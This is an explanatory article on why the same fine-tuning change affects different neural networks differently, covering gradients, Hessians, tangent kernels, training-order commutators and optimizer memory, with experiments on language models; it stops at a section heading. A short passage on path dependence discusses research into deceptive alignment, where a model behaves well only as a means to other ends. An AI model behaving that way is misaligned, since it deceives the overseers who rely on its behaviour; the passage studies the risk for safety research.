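# How fine-tuning effects depend on the prior state of a trained neural network

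## What it means to make the same change from a different starting point

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network after its main training, usually on a smaller and narrower dataset. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, or to add a language or a skill. The outcome depends on the fine-tuning data and settings, and also on the network's prior state. The prior state is the network's weights when fine-tuning begins, including properties that its test scores do not show. Two networks can go through the same fine-tuning and change by different amounts, sometimes in opposite directions, so a change tested on one model may not have the same effect on another.

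Whether fine-tuning affects two networks differently depends on what counts as the same change and how one measures the effect, and papers disagree on both.

### Training vocabulary

A neural network computes its outputs from a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs fall from the targets in the training data. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step moves all the weights a little way against the gradient, and the learning rate sets how far:

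$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\eta$ for the learning rate, and $\nabla L(\theta)$ for the gradient of the loss at those weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

Language models begin with pretraining, which trains them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides later training into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference fine-tuning, trains the model on pairs of responses to favour the preferred one over the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces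 its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. With verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward, for instance by checking a sum. LoRA can be used at any of these stages. It keeps the original weights fixed and learns a low-rank change to add to them, which takes far fewer numbers than the full weight matrices.

The stages of training differ greatly in size. For one version of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion weights, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists 6 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on a further mix of text. After that come about 2.3 million SFT examples, some 200,000 preference pairs and a reinforcement learning stage. Fine-tuning therefore starts from weights that have already been through much more training than it adds.

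### Same vector, same step, same recipe

A network's weights form a vector, a long list of numbers, and so does any change to them. In the strictest sense, making the same change to two networks means adding an identical vector to both. Some weight edits do this, as does reusing an update vector, which is a model's fine-tuned weights minus its starting weights. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) computed an update vector from one version of Meta's Llama model and added it to the next version without further training.

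The same change to a network's weights can affect its outputs differently depending on the weights it starts from. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) describes training as movement along a fixed set of directions in weight space. It accounts for this dependence by recalculating, at each point in the run, how movement along each direction changes the network's outputs. It then compares the result with a version that holds those effects at their values from the start of training. Both versions use the same directions and distances, so any gap between them comes from the change in the weights during training.

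The same training step is a looser notion, because the vector that a step adds in the formula above, $-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$, depends on $\theta$. Two networks given the same batch of data and the same learning rate will generally move in different directions. How quickly the gradient changes as the weights move depends on the curvature of the loss. The starting point also includes the state of the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into steps. Most optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, as Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) stress in their survey, *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, so two copies of a network with identical weights can take different steps on identical data. This memory is short. If each step multiplies the old average by $\beta$, a past gradient loses half its influence after $\log(0.5)/\log\beta$ steps, which is about 7 steps for $\beta = 0.9$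 and about 700 for $\beta = 0.999$. Still, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis complain that papers often don't say whether the experimenters reset these averages between phases.

A fine-tuning recipe repeats the update step many times with the same data and settings. Each step starts where the last one ended, so small differences can build up. It is also less clear than for a single step what counts as "the same." In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept the learning rate fixed across checkpoints for small models. For larger ones, they tuned it separately for each checkpoint and kept the run that did best on the fine-tuning task. The fixed rate tests what happens when a developer reuses old settings, and the tuned rate tests how well a developer could do after searching for new ones. They also added random noise to the weights of different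 checkpoints, drawing it from the same distribution each time, so its typical size was fixed but its direction was not.

With DPO, the same recipe can even have a different objective for each model. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, let $r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. This is a measure of how much likelier the response is under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, than under a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The DPO loss is then

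$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y^+) - r(y^-)\,]\big)$$

where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the preference pairs, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ (unrelated to the optimizer's) controls how far the model may move from the reference. When Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, put several models through one DPO recipe, the reference for each was that model's own checkpoint after SFT. The preference pairs were identical and the function to minimize was not. In reinforcement learning the data differ too, since each model trains on answers that it generated itself.

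The conclusions a finding supports depend on which sense of "the same change" it uses. Experiments that move an update from one model to another, or swap layers between models, mostly concern fixed vectors. They can show whether a stored patch will work elsewhere, but not whether retraining would work, because training computes a new vector for the new weights and may compensate for the difference. Arguments from the gradient and the curvature apply most directly to a single step and become less reliable as steps accumulate. Most comparisons between checkpoints of one pretraining run, between models with matching test scores, or between different models given the same data concern recipes. These come closest to what developers do, but they are poor evidence about mechanism, because if two models end up in different places, the recipe may have produced different vectors, or the models may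 have responded differently to similar ones, or both.

### Measuring the effect

Take any measurable behaviour and call its score $f$. The effect of a change is the score after it minus the score before it. Dependence on prior state is then the difference between that effect at two starting points, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$:

$$D = \big[f(\theta_A^{\text{after}}) - f(\theta_A)\big] - \big[f(\theta_B^{\text{after}}) - f(\theta_B)\big]$$

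Economists call this a difference-in-differences. Suppose a developer fine-tunes three checkpoints in the same way and counts how many of 100 harmful requests each one refuses. The scores are invented.

| Checkpoint | Refusals before | Refusals after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 45 | −15 |
| Q | 80 | 65 | −15 |
| R | 60 | 55 | −5 |

Q has the highest final score, but it started 20 ahead of P and lost exactly as many refusals. R lost the fewest refusals and still finishes 10 below Q. The dependence on prior state is zero between P and Q and 10 between R and P. Final scores are the right measure for choosing which model to release, but they combine differences in starting score with the effect of the training.

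Lu and colleagues make the same separation in their study of refusal. They define "erosion" as refusal before a training stage minus refusal after it, so a positive value means refusal fell. They then subtract one model's erosion from another's.

Lin and colleagues report scores for two base models with and without the same fine-tuning update, taken from Llama 3.0. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the update raises the Llama 3.0 base from 55.6 to 81.1 (25.5 points) and the Llama 3.1 base from 56.6 to 79.8 (23.2 points). On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, it adds more to the newer base, 46.9 points compared with 42.1. Anyone who claims that a change works less well on another model therefore has to say which behaviour they mean.

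Gaps of two to five points between single scores are also weak evidence. $D$ combines four measurements, so if their errors are independent and equally large, its standard error is twice that of one score. Repeated runs therefore matter more here than in an ordinary benchmark comparison.

The comparison also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose that fine-tuning cuts one model's error rate from 40% to 20% and another's from 20% to 10%. The effect is twice as large for the first model in percentage points, but proportionally the same for both, since each lost half its errors. Both measures are valid, and a small $D$ on one scale can vanish or change sign on another.

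### The interaction formula and its origin in genetics

The same quantity has another form, which is more convenient when the starting points differ in one known respect. Let $a$ be that difference, for example an earlier weight edit, and let $b$ be the change under study. Their interaction is

$$f(a \text{ and } b) - f(a) - f(b) + f(\text{neither})$$

Regrouping the terms gives $[f(a \text{ and } b) - f(a)] - [f(b) - f(\text{neither})]$, which is the effect of $b$ with $a$ present minus its effect with $a$ absent. The result is zero when the two effects are additive. Swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves it unchanged, so we cannot tell from a nonzero value which change modified the other.

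Geneticists call this epistasis, a term William Bateson coined in 1909. In one of his experiments with Reginald Punnett, a cross between white-flowered peas gave purple offspring. *Clinical Implications of Digenic Inheritance and Epistasis in Primary Immunodeficiency Disorders* recounts the explanation that two enzymes work one after the other to make the purple pigment, and the loss of either leaves the flower white. If purple scores 1 and white scores 0, a plant with both enzymes scores 1 and a plant that lacks one or both scores 0, so the interaction is $0 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 1$. Losing the second enzyme changes the flower's colour only if the first enzyme works, because without the first the flower is already white.

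Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, give the modern version of this arithmetic for mutations in proteins, and it also applies directly to fixed edits in a network. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) applies it to rows of weights in DNABERT-2, a model trained on DNA sequences. One pair of rows showed an interaction when both were removed together, and the same pair was dominant in a separate fit of all 45 pairs.

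The analogy has limits, partly because geneticists have used the term in two senses. Bateson was describing how one gene can mask another, whereas the statistician Ronald Fisher used "epistacy" for any departure from additive effects. *Link Functions in Multi-Locus Genetic Models* points out that these are different concepts and that blurring them has not helped. Only Fisher's concept matches the formula. Poelwijk and colleagues add that one must say what independent effects would look like before calling anything an interaction. For proteins that bind to each other, physics provides that definition, because independent effects add up in the binding energy. There is no comparable basis for choosing a scale for benchmark accuracy or refusal rates.

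Unlike a mutation, a fine-tuning run also can't be repeated exactly. If $b$ is a recipe, it produces a different vector when $a$ is present than when $a$ is absent, so the formula compares two outcomes of a procedure rather than the same edit in two settings. Networks also have no natural "wild type" to serve as the reference. Poelwijk and colleagues distinguish interactions relative to a single reference from interactions averaged over many backgrounds, and an experiment with two checkpoints can measure only the first kind. With many starting points, researchers can instead report how widely the effect varies. *Architecture-dependent Effects of Trade-offs on Evolutionary Navigability and Epistasis* (2026) does this for simulated mutations by taking the standard deviation of each mutation's effect across genetic backgrounds.

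Simple predictions can work even when there are interactions. Ehrenreich (2017), in *Epistasis*, notes that purely additive models explain most of the heritability of many traits and have served plant and animal breeders well. Researchers likewise need to measure case by case how much of a fine-tuning effect carries over from one model to another.

### High and low path dependence

In 2022, AI safety researchers considered the broader question of how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) call this sensitivity path dependence. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) wanted to estimate how often training would produce a model that behaves well only as a means to other ends. Too little was known about which solutions training favours, so he worked through one scenario with high path dependence and one with low. Hebbar and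 Hubinger's *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* then described what each would look like.

At the extreme of high path dependence, the final model depends strongly on the circuits (the working parts of its internal computation) that it learns early. These circuits vary between runs, and later training builds on them without ever deleting them, so the model's general character stays roughly constant through the late phases. At the extreme of low path dependence, different runs reach much the same result regardless of the order in which they learn things. Late training often replaces early circuits entirely, and the model's character can change drastically near the end.

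Path dependence affects how well a model's final properties can be predicted from its state partway through training. Suppose researchers can identify a model's goals halfway through training, while it is still fairly simple, but not at the end. If path dependence is high, their findings probably still hold for the finished model, and a correction made at the halfway stage has a good chance of lasting. If it is low, a late reorganization can invalidate those findings, and a safety property that looked stable can disappear near the end of training. However, high path dependence also means that two laboratories with slightly different procedures could end up with differently aligned models.

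Hebbar and Hubinger stayed mostly agnostic about whether path dependence is high or low, and expected the answer to vary by task and architecture. They also doubted whether a single scale could capture it, since how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one is a separate question from how well one run predicts another. They left open whether more of one kind of consistency means less of the other. One reader of the post cited earlier work on "ossification", in which pretraining makes a network slower to adapt, as evidence for high path dependence. Another cited induction heads as evidence for low path dependence, since these circuits, which continue patterns from earlier in a text, form at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes.

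Path dependence in this sense and $D$ measure different things, and they can even move in opposite directions. Suppose two checkpoints score 60 and 75. If further training brings both to 85, the effects are 25 and 10 and $D$ is 15, yet path dependence is low because the score no longer reflects their different histories. If training instead takes them to 70 and 85, $D$ is zero but the original gap remains. A difference in effects can therefore mean that training closed a gap between two models or that it opened one. Using matched checkpoints, with different histories but similar scores, removes most of this ambiguity, because a score gap that appears after identical training was not there before.

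## Why the effect of a training step depends on the current weights

Two networks can give identical outputs and still respond differently to the same training step, even if each has only two weights. The effect of the step depends on how changing the weights would change the outputs, and this can differ between the two networks.

### Two starting points with the same output

Take a model with no input whose output is the product of its weights, $f = w_1 w_2$. The starting points (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both output 1, so no test of the output can tell them apart. Let the target be 2 and the loss be half the squared difference, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 2)^2$. The gradient is the error multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to each weight:

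$$\nabla L = (w_1 w_2 - 2)\,(w_2,\; w_1)$$

The error is −1 at both starting points. At (1, 1) the gradient is (−1, −1), so a step with learning rate 0.1 moves the weights to (1.1, 1.1) and the output to 1.21. At (2, 0.5) the gradient is (−0.5, −2), so the same learning rate moves the weights to (2.05, 0.7) and the output to 1.435. The output rises more than twice as much when the step starts at (2, 0.5), even though the target, learning rate and initial loss are the same.

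The step added (0.1, 0.1) at one starting point and (0.05, 0.2) at the other. Each of these vectors also has a different effect depending on where one adds it. Trying both vectors at both starting points gives four outputs:

| Start | Output after adding (0.1, 0.1) | Output after adding (0.05, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| (2, 0.5) | 1.26 | 1.435 |

The gap between 1.21 and 1.435 comes partly from the different vector and partly from the different response to it, but the size of each part depends on which change we make first. If we change the starting point first, the response accounts for 0.05 of the gap and the vector for 0.175. If we change the vector first, the vector accounts for 0.05 and the response for 0.175. Both splits are correct, and they differ because the vector and the starting point interact. So when a fine-tuning recipe has different effects on two models,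 there may be no single way to divide the difference between the update and the model's response to it, even for someone who knows every weight.

### The second-order expansion

For a network of any size, the effect of a small weight edit $d$ on the loss follows from a Taylor expansion:

$$L(\theta + d) = L(\theta) + g \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d + \dots$$

Here $g$ is the gradient at $\theta$ and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the gradient for weight $i$ changes with weight $j$. The dots stand for terms of third order and higher, which are small if $d$ is small.

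Now make the same edit from a different start, $\theta + s$. The gradient there is about $g + Hs$. If the curvature is roughly the same at both places, the effect of the edit is $(g + Hs) \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2} d^{\top} H d$. Subtracting the effect at $\theta$ leaves

$$\big[L(\theta + s + d) - L(\theta + s)\big] - \big[L(\theta + d) - L(\theta)\big] \approx d^{\top} H s$$

The left-hand side is the interaction formula from genetics, applied to $s$ and $d$. The expansion therefore predicts an interaction from quantities at a single starting point. If $Hs$ is zero, moving the starting point along $s$ doesn't change the gradient, so any small edit has the same effect as before.

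$d^{\top} H s$ is the sum of $d_i H_{ij} s_j$ over all pairs of weights $i$ and $j$. If the starting points differ only in weight 2 and the edit changes only weight 1, the sum reduces to $d_1 H_{12} s_2$, so the off-diagonal entry $H_{12}$ measures how strongly the two weights interact. Diagonal entries matter when the edit changes a weight in which the starting points also differ.

The same expansion works for any smooth measure of behaviour. For the output $w_1 w_2$, the matrix of second derivatives has 0 on the diagonal and 1 off it. Moving from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) shifts the weights by $s = (1, -0.5)$, so the effect of adding (0.1, 0.1) should change by $0.1 \times (-0.5) + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.05$. This matches the table exactly because the third derivatives of a product of two weights are all zero.

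In the loss, interactions between weights depend on the training data as well as the network. With a target of 2, the Hessian of the loss at (1, 1) has 1s on the diagonal and 0s off it, so the weights don't interact to second order. With a target of 0, the off-diagonal entries are 2.

The example also shows how the approximation can fail. For the loss with target 2, $d^{\top} H s$ predicts that the effect of adding (0.1, 0.1) changes by +0.05 between (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), but the true change is −0.038. When the start moves only a tenth as far, to (1.1, 0.95), the prediction is 0.005 and the true change is 0.0057. The expansion is a good guide to nearby checkpoints, but it is of little use for comparing two models from different laboratories, whose weights may have nothing in common.

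If the weight change is random noise, the gradient term averages to zero, and the loss increases on average by half the noise variance times the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. The same noise therefore raises the loss more where the curvature is greater, so increasing curvature is one way a network could become more sensitive as pretraining goes on.

### The tangent kernel and the lazy regime

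Most of the gap between 1.21 and 1.435 comes from one quantity. A small change in the weights changes the output by about $\nabla f \cdot \Delta w$. A gradient step is $-\eta\,(f - y)\,\nabla f$, where $y$ is the target. Putting the two together gives

$$\Delta f \approx -\eta\,(f - y)\,\|\nabla f\|^2 = -\eta\,(f - y)\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

The sum of squares $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ is the tangent kernel of this model. It is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5), so the formula predicts rises of 0.2 and 0.425. The actual rises were 0.21 and 0.435. The remaining 0.01 in each case comes from second-order terms.

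A network has a tangent kernel value for every pair of inputs, $K(x, x') = \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x')$, which measures how far a training step on $x'$ moves the output on $x$. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses this definition to explain linearized networks, in which the output is a linear function of the weights. Linearized networks learn exactly as linear regression does, but with the tangent kernel in place of the usual measure of similarity between inputs.

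Ren and Sutherland applied the same reasoning to language models in 2025, and Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, build on their framework. In general form, one step on a training example $x_u$ changes the log-probabilities of the possible outputs for another input $x_o$ by about

$$\Delta \log \pi(x_o) \approx -\eta\; A(x_o)\; K(x_o, x_u)\; G(x_u)$$

$G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's outputs on the training example, so it shrinks as the model learns that example. $K$ determines how the update on that example carries over to $x_o$. $A$ converts a change in the model's raw scores into a change in log-probabilities, and it depends on the probabilities the model already assigns. All three factors depend on the current weights. The equation is a first-order approximation, so it omits terms that grow with the square of the step.

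In the linear or "lazy" regime, the gradients of the output barely change during training, so $K$ stays nearly constant. The two-weight model enters this regime if we change its output to $w_1 w_2 - 99$ and start at (10, 10), where the output is again 1. Reaching an output of 2 then moves each weight only to about 10.05 and raises the kernel from 200 to 202. In the original model, going from (1, 1) to an output of 2 moves each weight to about 1.41 and doubles the kernel. Very wide networks are lazy for a similar reason, since the change in output can be spread over many weights and each moves only slightly. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) traces the idea to results on infinitely wide networks, for which the kernel description of gradient descent is exact.

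In this regime, a given error on a given example produces nearly the same change in outputs at step 1,000 as at step 1. The errors still change during training, so the steps do too. Different starting points can also have different kernels. In the altered model, (20, 5) gives the same output as (10, 10) but has a kernel of 425 rather than 200, the same ratio as between (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) in the original model. Two lazy runs can therefore respond to training by very different amounts. A researcher can predict the outcome of a lazy run from its starting weights, and the outcome depends on those weights as much as ever.

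### How far real fine-tuning is linear

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) investigated why fine-tuning a model with a hundred million or more weights on a couple of dozen examples often doesn't cause the severe overfitting one would expect. They extended the kernel theory to Adam, a common optimizer, and tested it on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning often followed the kernel description when they posed a task as filling in a masked word in a prompt. The prompt presumably helps because it lets the model answer with predictions it already learned to make in pretraining.

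Later papers interpret this result differently. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites it, along with Ren and Sutherland's work, as evidence that language model fine-tuning is nearly linear. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the same experiments include cases where linearization fails. It adds a regularizer to bring fine-tuning into the linear regime, where the kernel can predict performance. If linear behaviour requires a regularizer, developers can't assume it in an ordinary fine-tuning run.

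*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) goes further and replaces fine-tuning with regression using the kernel at the pretrained weights, which takes less compute. It justifies this by citing earlier studies that found similar performance from the two methods in both vision and language. Similar performance is weaker evidence than a kernel that stays constant during fine-tuning, because two methods can score alike and still make different predictions.

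Theory also gives a reason to expect limits to linear behaviour. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reviews proofs that, on certain structured problems, fully nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernel methods because they learn new features. Learning new features changes the gradients of the network's output, so its kernel can't stay fixed. Linear behaviour seems most likely when fine-tuning mainly reuses what the network learned in pretraining.

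In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) tested whether a network's weights move along a small, fixed set of directions as it recovers a forgotten task. They trained a small network on a mixture of tasks, then on a single task until its performance on another got worse, then briefly on the mixture again to restore it. They repeated the procedure with LoRA on GPT-2 and its smaller version, DistilGPT-2. The gradients at any one checkpoint lay mostly in a few directions, but these accounted for only a modest part of the eventual change in the weights. Directions from the checkpoint before the forgetting accounted for almost none of it, and the set of useful directions changed substantially within 100 steps.

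The step directions change because of the curvature. One step changes the gradient from $g$ to about $g - \eta H g$, so the next step includes some of $Hg$, the one after that some of $H^2 g$, and so on. The path bends, but it can still stay within a few dimensions. In the LoRA experiments, the directions of the first several recovery steps captured 77% of the total change. Some overlap was inevitable because those steps are part of the total change.

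This drift is strong evidence against treating a task as one fixed direction in weight space. It is weaker evidence against the lazy regime, because the gradients of the loss can rotate there too, as errors shrink at different rates on different examples. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also say that their low-rank picture was only partly confirmed in models with around a billion weights, where it was hard to separate from sampling noise. When they made random changes to the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion, the loss was roughly linear at a noise scale of about $10^{-4}$ per weight.

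### Why the order of two steps matters

Training on one dataset changes the starting point for the next. With small steps, the expansion predicts how much this matters. Let $g_A$ and $H_A$ be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on dataset A at the original weights, and $g_B$ and $H_B$ those for dataset B. A step on A moves the weights to $\theta - \eta g_A$. The gradient on B there is

$$g_B(\theta - \eta g_A) = g_B - \eta H_B g_A + \dots$$

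After a step on B as well, the weights are

$$\theta_{AB} = \theta - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_B g_A + \dots$$

In the opposite order the last term becomes $\eta^2 H_A g_B$. The other terms are identical and cancel:

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} = \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B) + O(\eta^3)$$

Mathematicians call the vector in brackets a commutator, or Lie bracket, because it measures how much the result of two operations depends on their order. Sweeney (2026) proves the formula in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* and shows that the remainder is at most a constant times $\eta^3$ if the two Hessians change slowly enough near the starting weights.

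We can check this with the two-weight model. The weights start at (1, 1), A has target 2, and B has target 0. The gradients are $g_A = (-1, -1)$ and $g_B = (1, 1)$, and the Hessians from earlier have off-diagonal entries of 0 for A and 2 for B. Then $H_B g_A = (-3, -3)$ and $H_A g_B = (1, 1)$, so the commutator is (−4, −4). With $\eta = 0.1$, the predicted difference is −0.04 in each weight. Carrying out the steps gives (0.9669, 0.9669) for A then B and (1.0071, 1.0071) for B then A, an actual difference of −0.0402 in each weight. The output is lower when the model trains last on the target of 0.

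The effect of order also depends on the starting weights. From (2, 0.5), the same four steps give outputs of 0.791 for A then B and 1.148 for B then A, compared with 0.935 and 1.014 from (1, 1). The gap is about 4.5 times as large because, in this model, it grows as the square of the tangent kernel, which is 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and 2 at (1, 1). Order matters here because a step on A changes the error on B. It would matter even if the output were a linear function of the weights, since the part of each Hessian that comes from the curvature of the output cancels out of the commutator. Order effects therefore don't prove that a model has left the lazy regime.

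In ordinary training, the correction to the gradient can be large. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) estimated both $g_B$ and the curvature term $\eta H_B g_A$ during runs with AdamW, a version of Adam. Under most of the data orderings, the two nearly cancelled, and the remaining gradient was typically 30 to 55 times smaller than either. An expansion that assumes the curvature term is small would be of little use in such a run.

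### Tests on language models

Sweeney, of Sideplane AI, has tested the commutator in several 2026 papers. The main experiments use plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has no memory of past gradients. In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, he used the commutator to predict which of two training orders would give a lower loss on a third kind of text. A then B should be the better order if the product $g_E \cdot (H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$ is negative, where $g_E$ is the gradient on that third text.

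With one step on each dataset, the prediction was right in 82% to 92% of cases across four language models with 1 to 8 billion weights, compared with 50% for guessing. To keep the calculation manageable, Sweeney trained only 1% to 2% of each model's weights, all in the final layer. He also made predictions for Llama-3.2-1B from the starting weights alone and then trained it for longer. The AdamW figures come from separate runs with the same kind of prediction.

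| Steps on each dataset | Correct with SGD | Correct with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% | not reported |
| 5 | 94.3% | 47.7% |
| 10 | 89.4% | 51.3% |
| 20 | 81.5% | 57.1% |
| 50 | 65.3% | 46.7% |

After 50 steps on each dataset, the formula has lost most of its predictive power, and real fine-tuning runs usually last far longer. With AdamW, it does little better than guessing for any number of steps.

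Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, tested whether the order of training can be determined from the weights. Using the original model, both datasets and the two trained models, he projected the difference between the trained models onto the predicted commutator. The sign of the result correctly identified which model was trained in which order in 66 of 72 cases (92%), including every case for the models with 4 and 8 billion weights and 14 of 18 for the smallest model. The test requires both trained models. With only one, the corresponding test was at chance for three of the four original models and 78% accurate for the other, Qwen-3-4B.

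The commutator also predicts which tokens the order affects most. For code and legal text, for example, nine of the top twenty were single digits, perhaps because programs and statutes use numbers differently. Sweeney took the ten tokens predicted to contribute most to the loss gap between the two orders and reduced their weight in the loss by 90% during the step on A. In Qwen-3-4B, this closed a median of 32% of the gap over 90 trials. Doing the same with equally frequent tokens that had near-zero predicted contributions closed 0.2%. The original gaps were only about 0.007 in log-loss, and the intervention narrowed them in about three-quarters of trials.

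The 32% measures the effect of this particular intervention, not the share of the gap that the theory explains. Another experiment tested the formula more directly. After training with DPO on two sets of preference pairs, Sweeney subtracted the predicted difference $\eta^2(H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$ from one model's weights, which should turn it into approximately the other model. This closed a median of 77% of the loss gap. Adding the vector instead roughly doubled the gap, a random vector of the same length had almost no effect, and subtracting twice the predicted amount overshot, leaving the gap about as large as before. These controls make it unlikely that just any small change to the weights would have closed the gap.

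These results hold only under favourable conditions. Sweeney calibrated the learning rate for each model so that the second-order approximation would hold, aiming for a commutator between a hundredth and a tenth as large as the ordinary gradient. The theory predicts that the gap grows as the square of the number of steps, since several steps on the same batch act roughly like one longer step. In Qwen-3-4B, with the same batches repeated, the gap matched this prediction closely at first, but by eight steps on each dataset it was only 74% of the predicted size. With fresh batches at every step, the gap in that model grew about threefold over eight steps, compared with a predicted 64-fold. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, it grew 57-fold, much closer to the prediction.

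The trace also fades with further training. In 20 further runs on Qwen-3-4B, Sweeney trained both models on identical batches from a third dataset. Two runs had no clear trace to start with. In the other 18, the median fraction left along the original commutator direction was 27% after 4 more steps, 14% after 8 and 7% after 16. The sign reversed in some runs, including both that used code and legal text. A calculation at the starting weights therefore soon stops identifying which model came from which order. The two models have not necessarily become alike, since the difference between them may have moved into other directions. These tests don't cover the order of large training stages, which can last for thousands of steps.

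### Optimizers with memory

In the derivation above, the first-order terms cancelled because each gradient counted equally wherever it came in the sequence. This is no longer true if the optimizer keeps a running average of past gradients. A simple version, known as momentum, works like this:

$$m \leftarrow \beta m + (1 - \beta)\, g, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta m$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.9$, the average $m$ starts at zero, and there are two steps. One tenth of the gradient from step 1 enters the first update. Nine-tenths of that amount remains in $m$ and enters the second update as well, making 0.19 in total. The gradient from step 2 has had only one update, so it counts for 0.1. Reversing the order exchanges these weights, and to first order

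$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx -0.09\,\eta\,(g_A - g_B)$$

This difference is proportional to $\eta$, whereas the commutator term, which produces the difference under plain SGD, is proportional to $\eta^2$. For the two-weight model starting from (1, 1) with $\eta = 0.1$, the formula gives +0.018 per weight, and the actual difference is +0.0176. The sign is the opposite of the one under plain SGD because the optimizer has applied more of the first dataset's gradient than of the last dataset's gradient.

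*Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) works out the general case. With momentum, the gradient at position $r$ in a sequence of $K$ steps has a weight of $1 - \beta^{K-r+1}$. AdamW uses a similar average but divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradients, which gives each parameter its own step size. For 16 steps of AdamW with $\beta = 0.9$, the weight of a gradient falls from 0.815 at the start of the sequence to 0.100 at the end. Shrinking the learning rate doesn't remove this difference, because the averages decay by the same factor at each step regardless of how far the parameters move.

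Sweeney measured the effect by replaying the same batches in different orders from one saved optimizer state. The variance between orders grew as the learning rate to the power 1.83 for AdamW, 2.00 for momentum and 4.00 for SGD. The typical difference between orders is the square root of the variance, so it grows roughly in proportion to the learning rate for AdamW and momentum, and to its square for SGD.

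The effect is mostly local. With momentum, later updates apply the rest of each early gradient, so in a long run only the most recent few dozen gradients count unequally. Independent reshuffling can average out such effects over many stretches of training, but some noise remains at the end of a run. In one test, Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA for 512 AdamW steps on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 random orders for each. Comparing a single run of each mixture would have given the opposite sign from the average in 16.5% of cases at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and in 43.7%, close to chance, at $2 \times 10^{-4}$. By his sample-size formula, a reliable comparison would need about 8 runs of each mixture at the lower rate and more than 170 at the higher one. The same noise affects comparisons of how two checkpoints respond to fine-tuning.

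Order effects under AdamW can be predicted in at least some cases, despite the poor AdamW figures in the table above. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney recalculated the difference between two training orders with the optimizer's averages and step counter included, for one update on each dataset. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the predicted and actual differences in the weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. Applying the predicted correction closed an average of 79.5% of the loss gap over 18 experiments. He trained only part of the final layer, and the correction did not have to remain accurate over many steps.

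The average of squared gradients can also change how a model responds to later training. *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026) trained copies of one network by two routes, then compared how much each changed over ten further updates. Swapping the average gradients between the two while leaving their weights alone hardly affected the comparison, but swapping the averages of squared gradients reversed it. The difference between the routes went from +0.197 to −0.127 over 40 random seeds.

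## The same noise and the same recipe applied at successive stages of pretraining

Some developers of open language models publish checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Researchers can take several checkpoints from one run, apply the same change to each, and compare the damage. The checkpoints share an architecture and a random starting point, and each builds on the training of the ones before it. They differ mainly in how long they have been trained, although the learning rate usually changes during pretraining too.

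Springer and colleagues used this design and reported progressive sensitivity, in which a change of fixed size does more damage the longer the model has been pretrained. They also reported catastrophic overtraining, in which pretraining beyond some point leaves the changed model worse than if pretraining had stopped earlier. Sensitivity can rise without catastrophic overtraining, as long as the base model improves faster than the damage grows.

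### Fine-tuning checkpoints of OLMo-1B

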